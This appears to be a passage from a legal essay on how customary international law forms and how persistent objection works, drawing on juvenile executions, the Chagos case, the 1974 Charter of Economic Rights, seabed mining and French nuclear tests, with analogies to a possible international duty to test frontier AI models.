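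The US Supreme Court ended juvenile executions in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005). Missouri had sentenced Christopher Simmons to death for a murder he committed at seventeen. In 1989 the Court had allowed executions for crimes committed at sixteen or seventeen, but in *Roper* it held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing anyone for a crime committed under eighteen. The ruling also barred Nevada from executing Domingues.

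The majority relied mainly on American evidence. Thirty of the fifty states had rejected the juvenile death penalty, and the others seldom used it. The majority also reasoned that adolescents are less mature than adults and therefore less culpable. Justice Anthony Kennedy then turned to the rest of the world. He cited the children's convention and the covenant, and observed that the United States was the only country that still officially sanctioned the juvenile death penalty. He wrote that foreign opinion did not control the outcome but did confirm the majority's conclusion. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, objected to using foreign opinion even as confirmation.

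International law therefore had some persuasive influence on the decision but no binding force. The majority did not hold that custom or a peremptory norm bound the United States, and the American evidence it cited could probably have supported the result without the foreign material. American restraint since 2005 does not help to prove a customary ban either, because the Constitution requires it. Other countries' practice did influence American law, but only after American opinion had mostly turned against juvenile executions.

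### Exempting one state or stopping the rule

The United States was nearly alone in its position on juvenile executions, so the most it could hope for was an exemption from the ban. But a group of reluctant specially affected states might have stopped the ban from becoming law for any state.

The difference affects the burden of proof, because a state that claims an exemption must show its own record of objections, while a state that denies the rule exists can leave the proof to whoever asserts it. Governments can argue both points together, as the United States did over Domingues, and a leading AI state would be wise to do the same. If it relied only on its status as a specially affected state, and a court adopted the exposure reading and found that a rule had formed, the state would have no recorded objection to fall back on.

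Juvenile executions also show a problem with giving special weight to the states that engage in an activity. Under that approach, the four states that still executed juvenile offenders in the mid-1990s could have decided whether the ban became law. The last states to follow a practice would always have the greatest say over whether to prohibit it. The same objection applies if only the states that host frontier AI developers count in forming a rule on their models.

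### What an AI power would have to do

In the earlier example of a testing rule for frontier models, a leading AI state that wanted to stay exempt would have to say that it did not accept testing as a legal duty. It would have to object when other governments first described testing that way, or ideally when they began negotiating the text. Complaining that tests are expensive or slow would probably not be enough, since a state can dislike a rule and still accept it as law.

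The objection would also have to reach other states, so an internal memorandum would not count. A diplomatic note, a speech at the negotiating conference or an explanation of a vote would be enough, as with the nuclear-armed states' statements against a ban on nuclear weapons and a few states' objections to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Consistency would probably be the hardest part, because AI policy can change with each administration. If one president objected to the testing duty and the next signed a statement that international law required it, the exemption would probably be gone, and a third president could not restore it if the rule had formed in the meantime. Signing a declaration that only recommended testing would be a smaller threat to the exemption, particularly if the government repeated at the signing that it saw no legal duty. The government could also require tests at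 home and argue that the requirement did not rest on international custom. The United States made the same argument in the Domingues case about decisions against juvenile executions in Florida and Montana.

Even a state that had always objected to a rule would be bound by it if the rule became peremptory. That seems unlikely for a testing requirement, because states would have to accept both that the duty exists and that no state could ever depart from it. It is easier to imagine a peremptory rule against using AI to commit acts already under a peremptory ban, such as genocide, where an objection would have no effect from the start.

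An objection made after a rule has formed fails because the rule already binds the objector. The state is then either breaking the rule or asking others to change it. If late objections worked, any government could leave a rule once it became burdensome, and states that had relied on it would have no protection. A few scholars, including Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati, have argued for allowing some withdrawal from existing custom, but the International Law Commission says that "there is no such thing as a subsequent objector rule".

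Nobody announces when a custom forms, which makes it hard for governments to object in time. A court may work out the date years later, while deciding whether a state broke the rule. A government that waited to see whether the testing duty was serious could learn from the judgment that it had first protested a year too late.

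## Decolonisation: two General Assembly majorities, one of which made law

A vote in the UN General Assembly is one of the few occasions when nearly every government has to take a public position on a proposed rule. Newly independent states carried two resolutions through the Assembly, one on colonial rule in 1960 and one on economic relations, including foreign investment, in 1974. Both passed by large majorities without the support of the United States, Britain or France. The International Court of Justice later treated the 1960 resolution as a statement of customary law, but an arbitrator refused that status to the 1974 text.

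### A colony that Britain divided

Resolution 1514, of 14 December 1960, affirms that all peoples have the right to self-determination, meaning the right to choose their own political status. It calls for immediate steps to hand power to colonial peoples, and its sixth paragraph condemns attempts to break up a country's territory. The Assembly adopted it by 89 votes to none. The nine abstainers, which included most of the main colonial powers, were Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

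Five years later Britain was preparing Mauritius, its colony in the Indian Ocean, for independence. The United States wanted a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest of the Chagos Islands, which Britain governed as part of Mauritius. The Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, offered a 99-year lease, but Britain replied that the Americans would accept only the islands' detachment from Mauritius. Before Ramgoolam met the prime minister, Harold Wilson, in September 1965, Wilson's private secretary wrote that the object was "to frighten him with hope", meaning that Ramgoolam should hope for independence but fear he would not get it unless he gave way on the islands. Mauritian ministers agreed, and Britain detached the islands that November. Between 1967 and 1973 it removed the remaining islanders and barred those who had left from returning. Mauritius became independent in 1968 without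 the islands.

In December 1965 the General Assembly noted that detaching islands for a base would contravene resolution 1514, and invited Britain not to dismember Mauritius. In 2017 it asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the decolonisation of Mauritius had been lawful. Advisory opinions answer legal questions from UN bodies and carry authority, but do not themselves bind states. Rrecaj (2020), in *Legal Consequences of The Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius*, gives the vote on the request as 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions.

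### How the judges read the abstentions

In *Separation of the Chagos* (2019), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether self-determination was already customary law between 1965 and 1968. The court started from the UN Charter, a treaty Britain had ratified. The Charter names respect for self-determination among the UN's purposes and requires colonial powers to develop self-government. The court accepted that resolution 1514 was formally only a recommendation, but found that it had a "declaratory character", meaning it stated an existing rule.

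They relied partly on the resolution's wording, which affirms a right instead of expressing a hope, and partly on the vote. No state that took part had disputed that the right existed, and some abstainers had said only that carrying it out would take time. Practice also supported the rule, since 28 more territories became independent in the 1960s. The colonial powers had to let them go, so several of the states that had abstained were doing what the resolution asked.

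Britain argued that self-determination had not become customary law by 1968. Some participants added that, even if it had, a colonial power did not have to respect a colony's existing boundaries when it left. The judges answered that the right belongs to the people of the whole territory, and that no one had shown them a case after 1960 in which a UN body accepted that a colonial power could lawfully keep part of a colony. Britain also relied on the consent of the Mauritian ministers, but the judges found that a colony under British authority had not freely agreed.

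The British argument about dates has some force. Two of the texts that the judges cited, the human rights covenants of 1966 and a General Assembly declaration of 1970 that passed by consensus, came after Britain had detached the islands. The judges reasonably said that later texts can confirm an earlier rule, but relying on them makes it hard to tell when the rule formed. The point about boundaries also rests more on what UN bodies said than on what colonial powers accepted. But Britain had little evidence for its own position. A brief for Wilson asserted a legal right to detach the islands without Mauritian consent, but it was internal, and a state's legal view counts only if other states can know of it.

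### Britain's treaty with Mauritius

The judges held, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. In May 2019 the General Assembly voted 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain withdraw within six months, but Britain stayed.

Negotiations began in 2022, and the two governments signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. Mauritius would gain sovereignty over the islands. Britain would pay at least £120 million a year to lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, whose son Navin was prime minister when Mauritius signed, had offered a 99-year lease in 1965.

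The treaty is still not in force. The United States had welcomed it, but President Trump turned against it in January 2026, and the British bill needed for ratification ran out of time in May. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to disputes over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to allow offensive operations against Iran from the island. In September Britain's defence secretary said the government "can't go ahead without American support". Le Mauricien's *Debriefing post-CHOGM* (2026) reports that the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of reworking the agreement after a Commonwealth summit in early November. The two prime ministers also promised a joint plan, with a first deadline in December, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre*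 (2026).

Later that month, in Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*, Ramgoolam held to the deadline and kept other legal options open. He also reminded Britain of article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying it.

The opinion probably helped persuade Britain to negotiate, because a base on territory that the UN's main court considers unlawfully held has an uncertain future. But more than seven years later Britain still governs the islands, and in practice its compliance depends on the United States, which is not a party to the treaty.

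### The 1974 Charter

The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States began as a proposal by Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, in 1972. Western governments did not oppose the idea at first. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Charter of the economic rights and duties of states* (1972) shows that Belgium, Canada, Denmark and France voted for a resolution on drafting it. They later disagreed with the sponsors over the content, above all article 2, which deals with nationalisation.

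The United Nations committee report on the draft contains both sides' versions. In the sponsors' text, a state that nationalised foreign property "should" pay appropriate compensation, taking into account its own laws and whatever circumstances it considered pertinent. Its own courts would settle any dispute unless the states concerned agreed otherwise. This would have ended the right of investors' home states to object that a payment was too low under international law. Fourteen states, including the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan, proposed instead that a state could nationalise only for a public purpose and with just compensation, and had to honour its international obligations.

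The sponsors did try to win them over. The UN General Assembly's *1647th meeting* (1974) records that Mexico announced two late changes, which removed a reference to codifying rules and a phrase calling the Charter a first step in codifying the subject. Mexico's delegate also told governments not to fear that the text would create legal difficulties for them. The Western European states still asked for a postponement until 1975 and lost by 81 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions. Argentina's delegate said that objections from some states, even the most powerful in the world, would not take away the Charter's value.

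Six days later the General Assembly adopted the Charter by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974). Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States voted against. Austria, Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain abstained. China voted in favour but warned that the Charter would remain "only a text on paper" until states had struggled to carry it out.

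Some of the 120 states that voted for the Charter did not accept article 2 as it stood. Sweden said that an international court should settle compensation disputes once national remedies had been exhausted. Thailand said after the vote that it had never nationalised foreign property and would continue to respect international law.

### *Texaco v Libya*

The Charter soon came up in a dispute over oil. Between 1955 and 1968 Libya had granted fourteen concessions to two American companies, Texaco and California Asiatic. Each contained a stabilisation clause, which barred the government from changing the companies' contractual rights without their consent. Libya nationalised 51 per cent of the business in 1973 and the rest in 1974. The companies went to arbitration, but Libya only submitted a memorandum arguing that there should be no arbitration. The president of the International Court of Justice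 appointed a French law professor, René-Jean Dupuy, as sole arbitrator.

Dupuy accepted much of what the newly independent states had argued. In the award, which TransLex excerpts as *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), he called a state's right to nationalise unquestionable and based it on custom. But he held that Libya had used its sovereignty to make a binding promise to the companies and could not cite that sovereignty to break it.

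That left the question whether UN resolutions had removed international law from such disputes. Dupuy compared the 1974 Charter with resolution 1803 of 1962, on permanent sovereignty over natural resources. Both let states nationalise and speak of appropriate compensation, but resolution 1803 requires the compensation to comply with international law as well as local law, and it says that states must observe investment agreements in good faith. The Assembly had adopted it by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, and the United States, most Western governments and many developing ones voted in favour. Dupuy found that a majority drawn from the various groups of states had supported it, and he took it to reflect custom. The Charter's article 2, by contrast, had no support from the developed market economies that carried on most international trade. The Charter's sponsors had also dropped the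 language on codification to win Western votes, and Dupuy's noting of this counted against them.

The totals alone cannot explain this preference, since 88 per cent of the states that voted or abstained supported the Charter and 86 per cent supported resolution 1803. The majorities differed in which states they included. Dupuy slightly overstates the breadth of support for resolution 1803, because the Soviet Union and its allies abstained and France voted against it. But its majority included states that would have to pay compensation as well as states whose companies would receive it.

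In *Libyan American Oil Company (Liamco) v. Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), decided three months later and also about Libya's nationalisations, the arbitrator Sobhi Mahmassani gave the resolutions more weight. He treated UN resolutions on natural resources as evidence of the dominant trend of opinion, if not a source of law, and awarded equitable compensation instead of applying the stricter standard that Western governments favoured. A contested majority may therefore weaken an old rule without replacing it. Libya settled with Texaco and its partner for $152 million in crude oil. In the following decades many of the Charter's supporters signed investment treaties that promised foreign companies compensation and international arbitration, and Sulaiman counts the Charter among the reforms that did not achieve their ambitions.

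### What an abstention means

In the General Assembly an abstention does not affect whether a resolution passes, because only votes for and against count towards the majority. Its legal meaning depends mostly on how the government explains it. Some of the states that abstained in 1960 said that independence would take time, which concedes that colonial peoples had a right to it. Canada, by contrast, objected to the rule itself when it abstained in 1974. It told the Assembly that it could not accept a text that would let a state confiscate foreign property, and it complained that article 2 left out international law.

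An unexplained abstention does not show that a state accepts a rule, so it cannot prove opinio juris by itself. It is also unlikely to exempt the state as a persistent objector, since that requires a clearly expressed objection. A state that wants the exemption is safer voting against, as some states have judged in the votes on autonomous weapons, though a government can also vote against a text for reasons unrelated to the law.

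Suppose the Assembly declared that international law requires independent testing of frontier models, and 140 states voted in favour while the United States and China abstained. If both said that they agreed with the principle but that the testing methods were not ready, their position would be close to that of the colonial powers in 1960. If both said that no such duty existed, their position would be closer to that of the capital exporters in 1974, and the 140 votes would probably not be enough to make law. The sponsors would do better with a weaker text that both states supported, as long as it still stated a duty.

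### The advantage of hindsight

The Chagos opinion is less encouraging for sponsors of new rules than it looks. By the time the judges ruled, 58 years after resolution 1514, nearly all colonies had become independent and no government defended colonial rule, so the judges could see how state practice had developed. A court ruling in 1961 would have found that most of the main colonial powers had abstained on the resolution, that France was fighting to keep Algeria and that Portugal did not intend to leave Africa. It might well have reasoned as Dupuy did about the Charter.

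It is also unclear how much the resolution contributed. The judges saw a clear relationship between it and the decolonisation that followed, and noted that the process had accelerated in 1960, when eighteen countries became independent. But all eighteen were independent before the Assembly voted on 14 December. Britain and France were already leaving most of their colonies, partly because staying had become expensive, and had largely decided to do what the resolution described as a duty.

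The judges quoted the passage from the 1969 North Sea judgment that requires states to act from a sense of legal obligation, but they did not ask whether each grant of independence met that requirement. The 1969 judges had asked this about the agreed boundaries. The UN Charter made it easier to skip that question, because every member had already accepted self-determination as one of the UN's purposes. No treaty so widely accepted mentions testing AI models, so a court would have more reason to ask whether a state tested them because it thought the law required it.

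## The deep seabed: a regime for a technology that few states had

Developing countries also used their majority in the General Assembly to try to regulate an industry before it existed. In the 1960s it began to look possible to mine the deep ocean floor for polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Only companies in a few industrial states had any prospect of doing so. Most other governments feared that those companies would take the best sites before discussing the rules. Governments without AI laboratories are in a similar position today relative to the United States and China.

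### A moratorium, a declaration and a treaty

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that states treat the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. On 15 December 1969 the General Assembly adopted a moratorium, resolution 2574 D, under which states and companies were to refrain from exploiting the area until an international regime existed. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States voted against and maintained that the resolution was only a recommendation. The vote was poor evidence of law because the majority lacked most of the states able to mine. Dupuy later applied similar reasoning to the 1974 Charter.

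The sponsors won much broader support a year later for the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970). It passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, according to the Assembly's voting record, and the United States voted for it. Under the Declaration, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, no state may claim any part of it, and mining there must benefit mankind as a whole.

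Industrial states could support this text partly because it left the hardest question for later. Mining was to follow "the international regime to be established", and nobody could acquire rights incompatible with that regime, but the Declaration did not explicitly require mining to wait for it. The regime was also to be set up by a treaty "of a universal character, generally agreed upon". A government with mining companies could expect to help write that treaty and, if it disliked the result, could argue that the treaty was not generally agreed.

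Negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lasted until 1982. Part XI of the convention covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls "the Area". It created the International Seabed Authority to control all mining there and share out the proceeds. No state or company may acquire rights to the minerals except under its rules. The Authority was also to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Each private applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

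The Reagan administration asked for changes, did not get enough of them and voted against the Convention. The conference adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted against, mostly for reasons unrelated to mining. Britain and West Germany abstained, while France and Japan voted in favour.

### Licences that a few states agreed to respect

The United States already had an alternative. Under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to explore the international seabed and permit them to mine it. Congress meant the Act to be temporary, until there was a treaty that the United States could join.

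France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan passed similar laws in the early to mid-1980s (Derrig and Hassanali, 2025, *Understanding Executive Order 14285*). The group agreed to recognise one another's licences. An American licence was valuable because the states most able to challenge a company's claim to a site had promised to respect it. Derrig and Hassanali think the arrangement could have worked in practice. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, all for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, but commercial mining did not follow.

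By then there were two systems. Most of the world's states supported the Convention, but the small group of licensing states had most of the technology. The Convention received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993 and would enter into force a year later. Nearly all sixty ratifications came from developing countries, so the Authority was about to start work without the money to run a mine and without the states whose companies it was supposed to regulate.

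### What the industrial states gained in 1994

The UN secretary-general had begun informal talks on Part XI in 1990. They led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which the Assembly adopted that July by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Despite its modest title, the Agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with Part XI, and its annex disapplies one provision of the Convention after another. The preamble mentions "a growing reliance on market principles". The main changes to the mining rules were these:

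| | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states had to fund its first mine. | No state has to fund it. It must start with joint ventures and accept the same obligations as private contractors. |
| Technology | Contractors had to sell the Enterprise mining technology that it could not buy on the open market. | The Enterprise and developing states buy on commercial terms or form joint ventures. If that fails, governments promise to cooperate. |
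| Output | A ceiling on production protected countries that mine the same metals on land. | There is no ceiling. Developing countries that suffer serious losses can get help from a fund. |
| Amendments | A review conference could eventually have changed the system for all members by a three-quarters majority. | There is no such conference. Amendments must first get through the Authority's Council, by consensus. |

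The agreement also made it easier for companies that had explored under the rival system to qualify. The Authority had to treat a company as financially and technically qualified if its sponsoring government certified that it had spent at least $30 million on seabed research and exploration.

The changes to voting were at least as valuable. The Council, the Authority's executive body, has 36 members. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, four to states that have invested heavily in seabed mining and four to major exporters. The rest go to developing countries with particular interests and to states chosen for geographical balance. Each group of four votes as a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form another. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it, so three investing states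 can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

The voting rule for mining applications favors the applicant. If the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two supportive states in a chamber of four are therefore enough to prevent a rejection. If the Council fails to decide in time, normally within 60 days, the application is approved by default.

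One of the consumers' seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, if that state wants it. That was the United States, which would keep its claim to the seat even if China's economy became larger, because the date is fixed. The Assembly, where every member has a vote, cannot make financial decisions alone either. It must base them on recommendations from a Finance Committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The committee must include the five largest contributors until the Authority can cover its own expenses.

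The developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the ban on national claims, the reserved sites and the Authority's exclusive control over mining. Mexico, which in 1983 had been the third state to ratify the Convention, said in the UN General Assembly debate on the Agreement that it was satisfied that the talks had resolved the differences over Part XI. The developing countries had given up most of the redistribution they had wanted in the 1970s, but they had spent a decade with a treaty that the main investors would not join.

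The Agreement could enter into force only after 40 states had accepted it, including seven with a stake in early seabed investment, at least five of them developed. This requirement was close to the participation of specially affected states that the International Court of Justice had looked for in 1969, but the negotiators specified which states belonged to that group, as the judges had not.

The concessions brought in nearly all the states they were meant to attract. Germany joined the Convention in 1994, Italy in 1995, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. China ratified in 1996. The Authority's members are now 171 states and the European Union, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

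The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994 and applied it provisionally from that November, but the Senate never consented to ratification. Derrig and Hassanali attribute this to opposition from part of the Republican Party. Provisional membership ended in 1998 at the latest, and the country became an observer without a vote or a seat on the Council. Yet American officials have often said that much of the Convention, including its rules on navigation, reflects customary law. The United States therefore relies on large parts of a treaty that other states negotiated as a single package, but remains outside the part on mining.

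### American licences since 2025

In practice, the United States left the international seabed to the Authority for three decades. NOAA renewed old exploration licences, two of which Lockheed Martin still holds, but never issued a permit to mine, according to *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025), a note published by the American Society of International Law.

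President Trump changed course on 24 April 2025 with Executive Order 14285. It directs officials to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 Act, including for the international seabed, and does not mention the Authority or international law. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for two exploration licences and a permit to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Other subsidiaries of the firm, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts from the Authority.

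The company had a real grievance. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts but no rules for commercial mining, despite targets of 2020 and then 2025. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company wants to mine can give the Council two years to finish the rules. After that, the Council must consider and provisionally approve applications even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru used this clause, and the deadline passed in 2023. The Council has said repeatedly that nobody should mine until the rules exist. Gerard Barron, the company's chief executive, accused member states of "repeatedly breaching" the Convention. Some of the delay, though, comes from the Convention's requirement that the Council adopt mining rules by consensus, which protects states in the minority.

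Other companies followed, and by May 2026 eight were seeking American permits to explore or mine in US or international waters (Northey 2026, *'Dot-com boom'?*). *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive, October 2026) reports that in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas companies had sought or obtained under American law were about half as large as those the Authority had designated for mining. Some overlapped with sites that the Authority had already contracted out or was holding in reserve, partly for the benefit of developing countries. Commercial seabed mining had not begun anywhere.

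NOAA has since certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, its first certification under the 1980 Act since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that the agency had kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Certification does not itself grant a licence. On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

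The seabed leases that the United States awarded later in November are a separate matter, because they lie off American Samoa and the Convention allows every coastal state to mine its own continental shelf. They cover 31.5 million acres of federal waters, for which a private bidder offered $6 million (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

Reactions to the 2025 order were mostly hostile. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Reis de Carvalho, said that no state had the right to exploit the Area unilaterally and that this prohibition was commonly understood to bind non-parties. A European Commission spokesperson agreed. China's foreign ministry said that the American move "violates international law", so here one leading AI state is defending the majority's treaty against the other. China also has a commercial reason to object,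 since the order is meant to reduce American dependence on Chinese minerals.

The Authority cannot discipline the United States, but it can investigate companies that hold its contracts. In response to the American order, the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to look into possible breaches by contractors. The Metals Company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries then brought the first contentious cases heard by the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the Convention's tribunal (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). On 18 July 2026 the judges let the inquiry continue but required procedural safeguards (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026).

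The Council also extended the Nauruan subsidiary's disputed contract that month and again put off the mining rules, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The company can thus keep its place under the Authority while it waits for an American permit. Talks on the rules will continue into 2027. *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again* (Hutchins, 2026) reports that 43 governments support a moratorium. The Assembly's majority took the same position in 1969.

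### Does the ban bind the United States?

Derrig and Hassanali set out two arguments that it does. The first is that the common-heritage articles have become customary international law. Participation in the Convention is close to universal, and the United States has endorsed the principle. Congress said in the 1980 Act that it wanted a treaty to give "legal definition" to common heritage. In July 2024 the American delegation praised the Authority's thirty years of work and looked forward to contributing to its next decade.

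The second argument is that the United States signed the 1994 Agreement and so has an interim duty not to defeat its purpose, the same duty that Mauritius has invoked against Britain over the Chagos treaty. Licensing mining outside the Authority would arguably breach that duty. The United States has never ended the duty by formally announcing that it will not ratify.

Washington has traditionally answered that it accepts the principle of common heritage but that the principle's requirements are unsettled. Its allies took the same view in the 1980s, and Washington argued in much the same way about juvenile executions. The 2025 order asks for a report on a possible international mechanism for sharing benefits, and Derrig and Hassanali suggest that this could help Washington revive the argument. The United States might then claim to respect common heritage while running its own licensing system.

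The case for custom has other weaknesses. Nearly all the states that refrain from unilateral mining are parties to the Convention, so they may be following the treaty rather than custom. American restraint would be better evidence, but mining was unprofitable for most of those years. The alleged rule is also unusually demanding for custom. It would require miners to obtain a contract from an organisation that accepts applications from private companies only if a member state sponsors them. American firms would have to find a foreign sponsor or stay out. It is easier to show that custom forbids states from claiming sovereignty over the deep seabed, and the 1980 Act itself disclaims any such sovereignty.

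If the wider ban has become custom, the United States would need to be a persistent objector to be exempt. President Reagan objected early, declaring in March 1983 that seabed mining remained a lawful freedom of the high seas, open to all nations. The later record is much weaker. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, applied it provisionally and took part in the Authority's meetings as an observer until 2024, without persistently objecting to the Authority's work. It can cite its repeated renewals of old licences as objections, but routine renewals are not a clear way to object.

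The United States would probably breach customary law if it permitted mining, though this is arguable. The 1994 Agreement made the case against it much stronger. In the 1980s the United States could argue that several of the states with the technology rejected the Authority, which would have been a serious obstacle to any customary rule. Its partners from that time have all since joined, so it would now have to rely on its own objections.

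No court is likely to settle the question, because the United States is outside the Convention and has withdrawn from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Derrig and Hassanali expect practical obstacles to matter more. No other state now has an arrangement to recognise American licences, so a company that mined under one might struggle to sell the metal or find finance. The law firm Clifford Chance also warns investors, in *The race to mine the seabed* (2026), that competing frameworks create uncertainty.

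### What a similar bargain on AI would involve

Sponsors of an AI treaty could make the same kind of offer. They might drop a duty to share model weights (the files that contain a trained model) or a demand that rich states pay for an international laboratory. They could also give the states that host frontier developers a chamber that can block decisions, and delay the treaty's entry into force until some of those states have joined. The Council of Europe has already diluted its AI convention to win American support.

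The seabed negotiators made large concessions, and the United States still stayed out. But the concessions won over its allies, which is why an American mining licence offers less security now than it did in 1984. Similar concessions on AI might be worth making even if only one of the two leading AI states accepted the agreement, or if neither did but the next few states to host frontier developers joined.

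AI developers need other governments less than seabed miners do. A mining claim in the middle of the Pacific has little value unless other states respect it, whereas a company can train a model in Texas without any foreign government's recognition. It needs foreign governments mainly to sell abroad. The seabed negotiators also had plenty of time, because mining stayed unprofitable throughout the 27 years between Pardo's proposal and the 1994 Agreement.

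## Nuclear weapons: tests that stopped and a ban that the armed states reject

Nuclear-armed states resemble the leading AI states more closely than seabed miners do, because they can build what they want at home without any other government's recognition. Other governments have tried for six decades to restrict them. No state now tests nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although France and China never joined the treaty against it. But no nuclear-armed state has accepted a general ban on using or possessing the weapons.

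### Two powers outside the test ban

By the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded hundreds of nuclear devices above ground, and fallout was turning up in milk and children's teeth far from the test sites. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as the debris stays within the testing state's borders. More than 120 states have joined.

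France had first tested a bomb in 1960, and China would in 1964. Both saw the treaty as a way for the established nuclear powers to protect their lead, and China called it a fraud. From 1966 France tested over Moruroa, an atoll in French Polynesia, and wind carried some fallout to Australia and New Zealand.

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. Australia argued that the fallout violated its sovereignty, that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas, and that customary international law now prohibited atmospheric testing. In June the judges provisionally ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, never appeared, and tested again that summer and the next. New Zealand sent a frigate to the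 test zone in protest, with a cabinet minister on board.

Australia would have struggled to prove a custom against atmospheric tests. Most of the states that refrained from them had promised to do so in the treaty, and two of the five declared nuclear powers were still testing. Judge Petrén thought that a single large Chinese test was enough to refute the claim, and that it would be unrealistic to ignore the attitude of the world's most populous state. *Word Made Law*, a law journal article on the judgments, suggests that a majority might have found no custom binding on states outside the treaty, and that the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. Judge Gros pointed out that Australia itself had approved of earlier British and American tests and taken part in some. Britain had tested in South Australia, where a 1953 explosion blinded the Aboriginal campaigner Yami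 Lester, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

### How France bound itself

The judges never had to decide whether the custom existed, because French officials began saying that the atmospheric tests were ending. In June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. A note to New Zealand added that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing dropped that qualification and told a press conference that this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he agreed when someone remarked that he had left out the qualification.

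In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that France's public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests legally bound it, so Australia had got what it wanted and the court had nothing left to decide.

Under the rule the judges applied, a state takes on a legal obligation if it makes a public declaration, spoken or written, and intends to be bound by it. The speaker need not address it to a particular state, and other states need not accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. The obligation rests on good faith, since other governments may rely on the declaration and are entitled to insist that the state respect it. The speaker must be able to commit the state, as a president can. Judges read a declaration narrowly if it would limit the state's freedom of action.

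The finding that France intended to be bound is the weakest part of the judgment. France had never described its statements as a legal promise, and it had consistently maintained that its tests broke no rule of international law. Australia's attorney-general told the Senate in September 1974 that Australia had nothing from France that legally protected it against further tests. The judges based their finding on the president's office, the clarity of his words and the fact that he spoke while the case was pending. They declined to reopen the hearings to let the parties comment on the later statements.

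Later judges have been more cautious. In 1986 a chamber of the same court held that Mali was not bound by its president's remark to a journalist that it would accept an African commission's findings on its border with Burkina Faso. One reason was that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on unilateral declarations require clear and specific terms and resolve doubts in favour of the narrower reading.

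### What a promise does without custom

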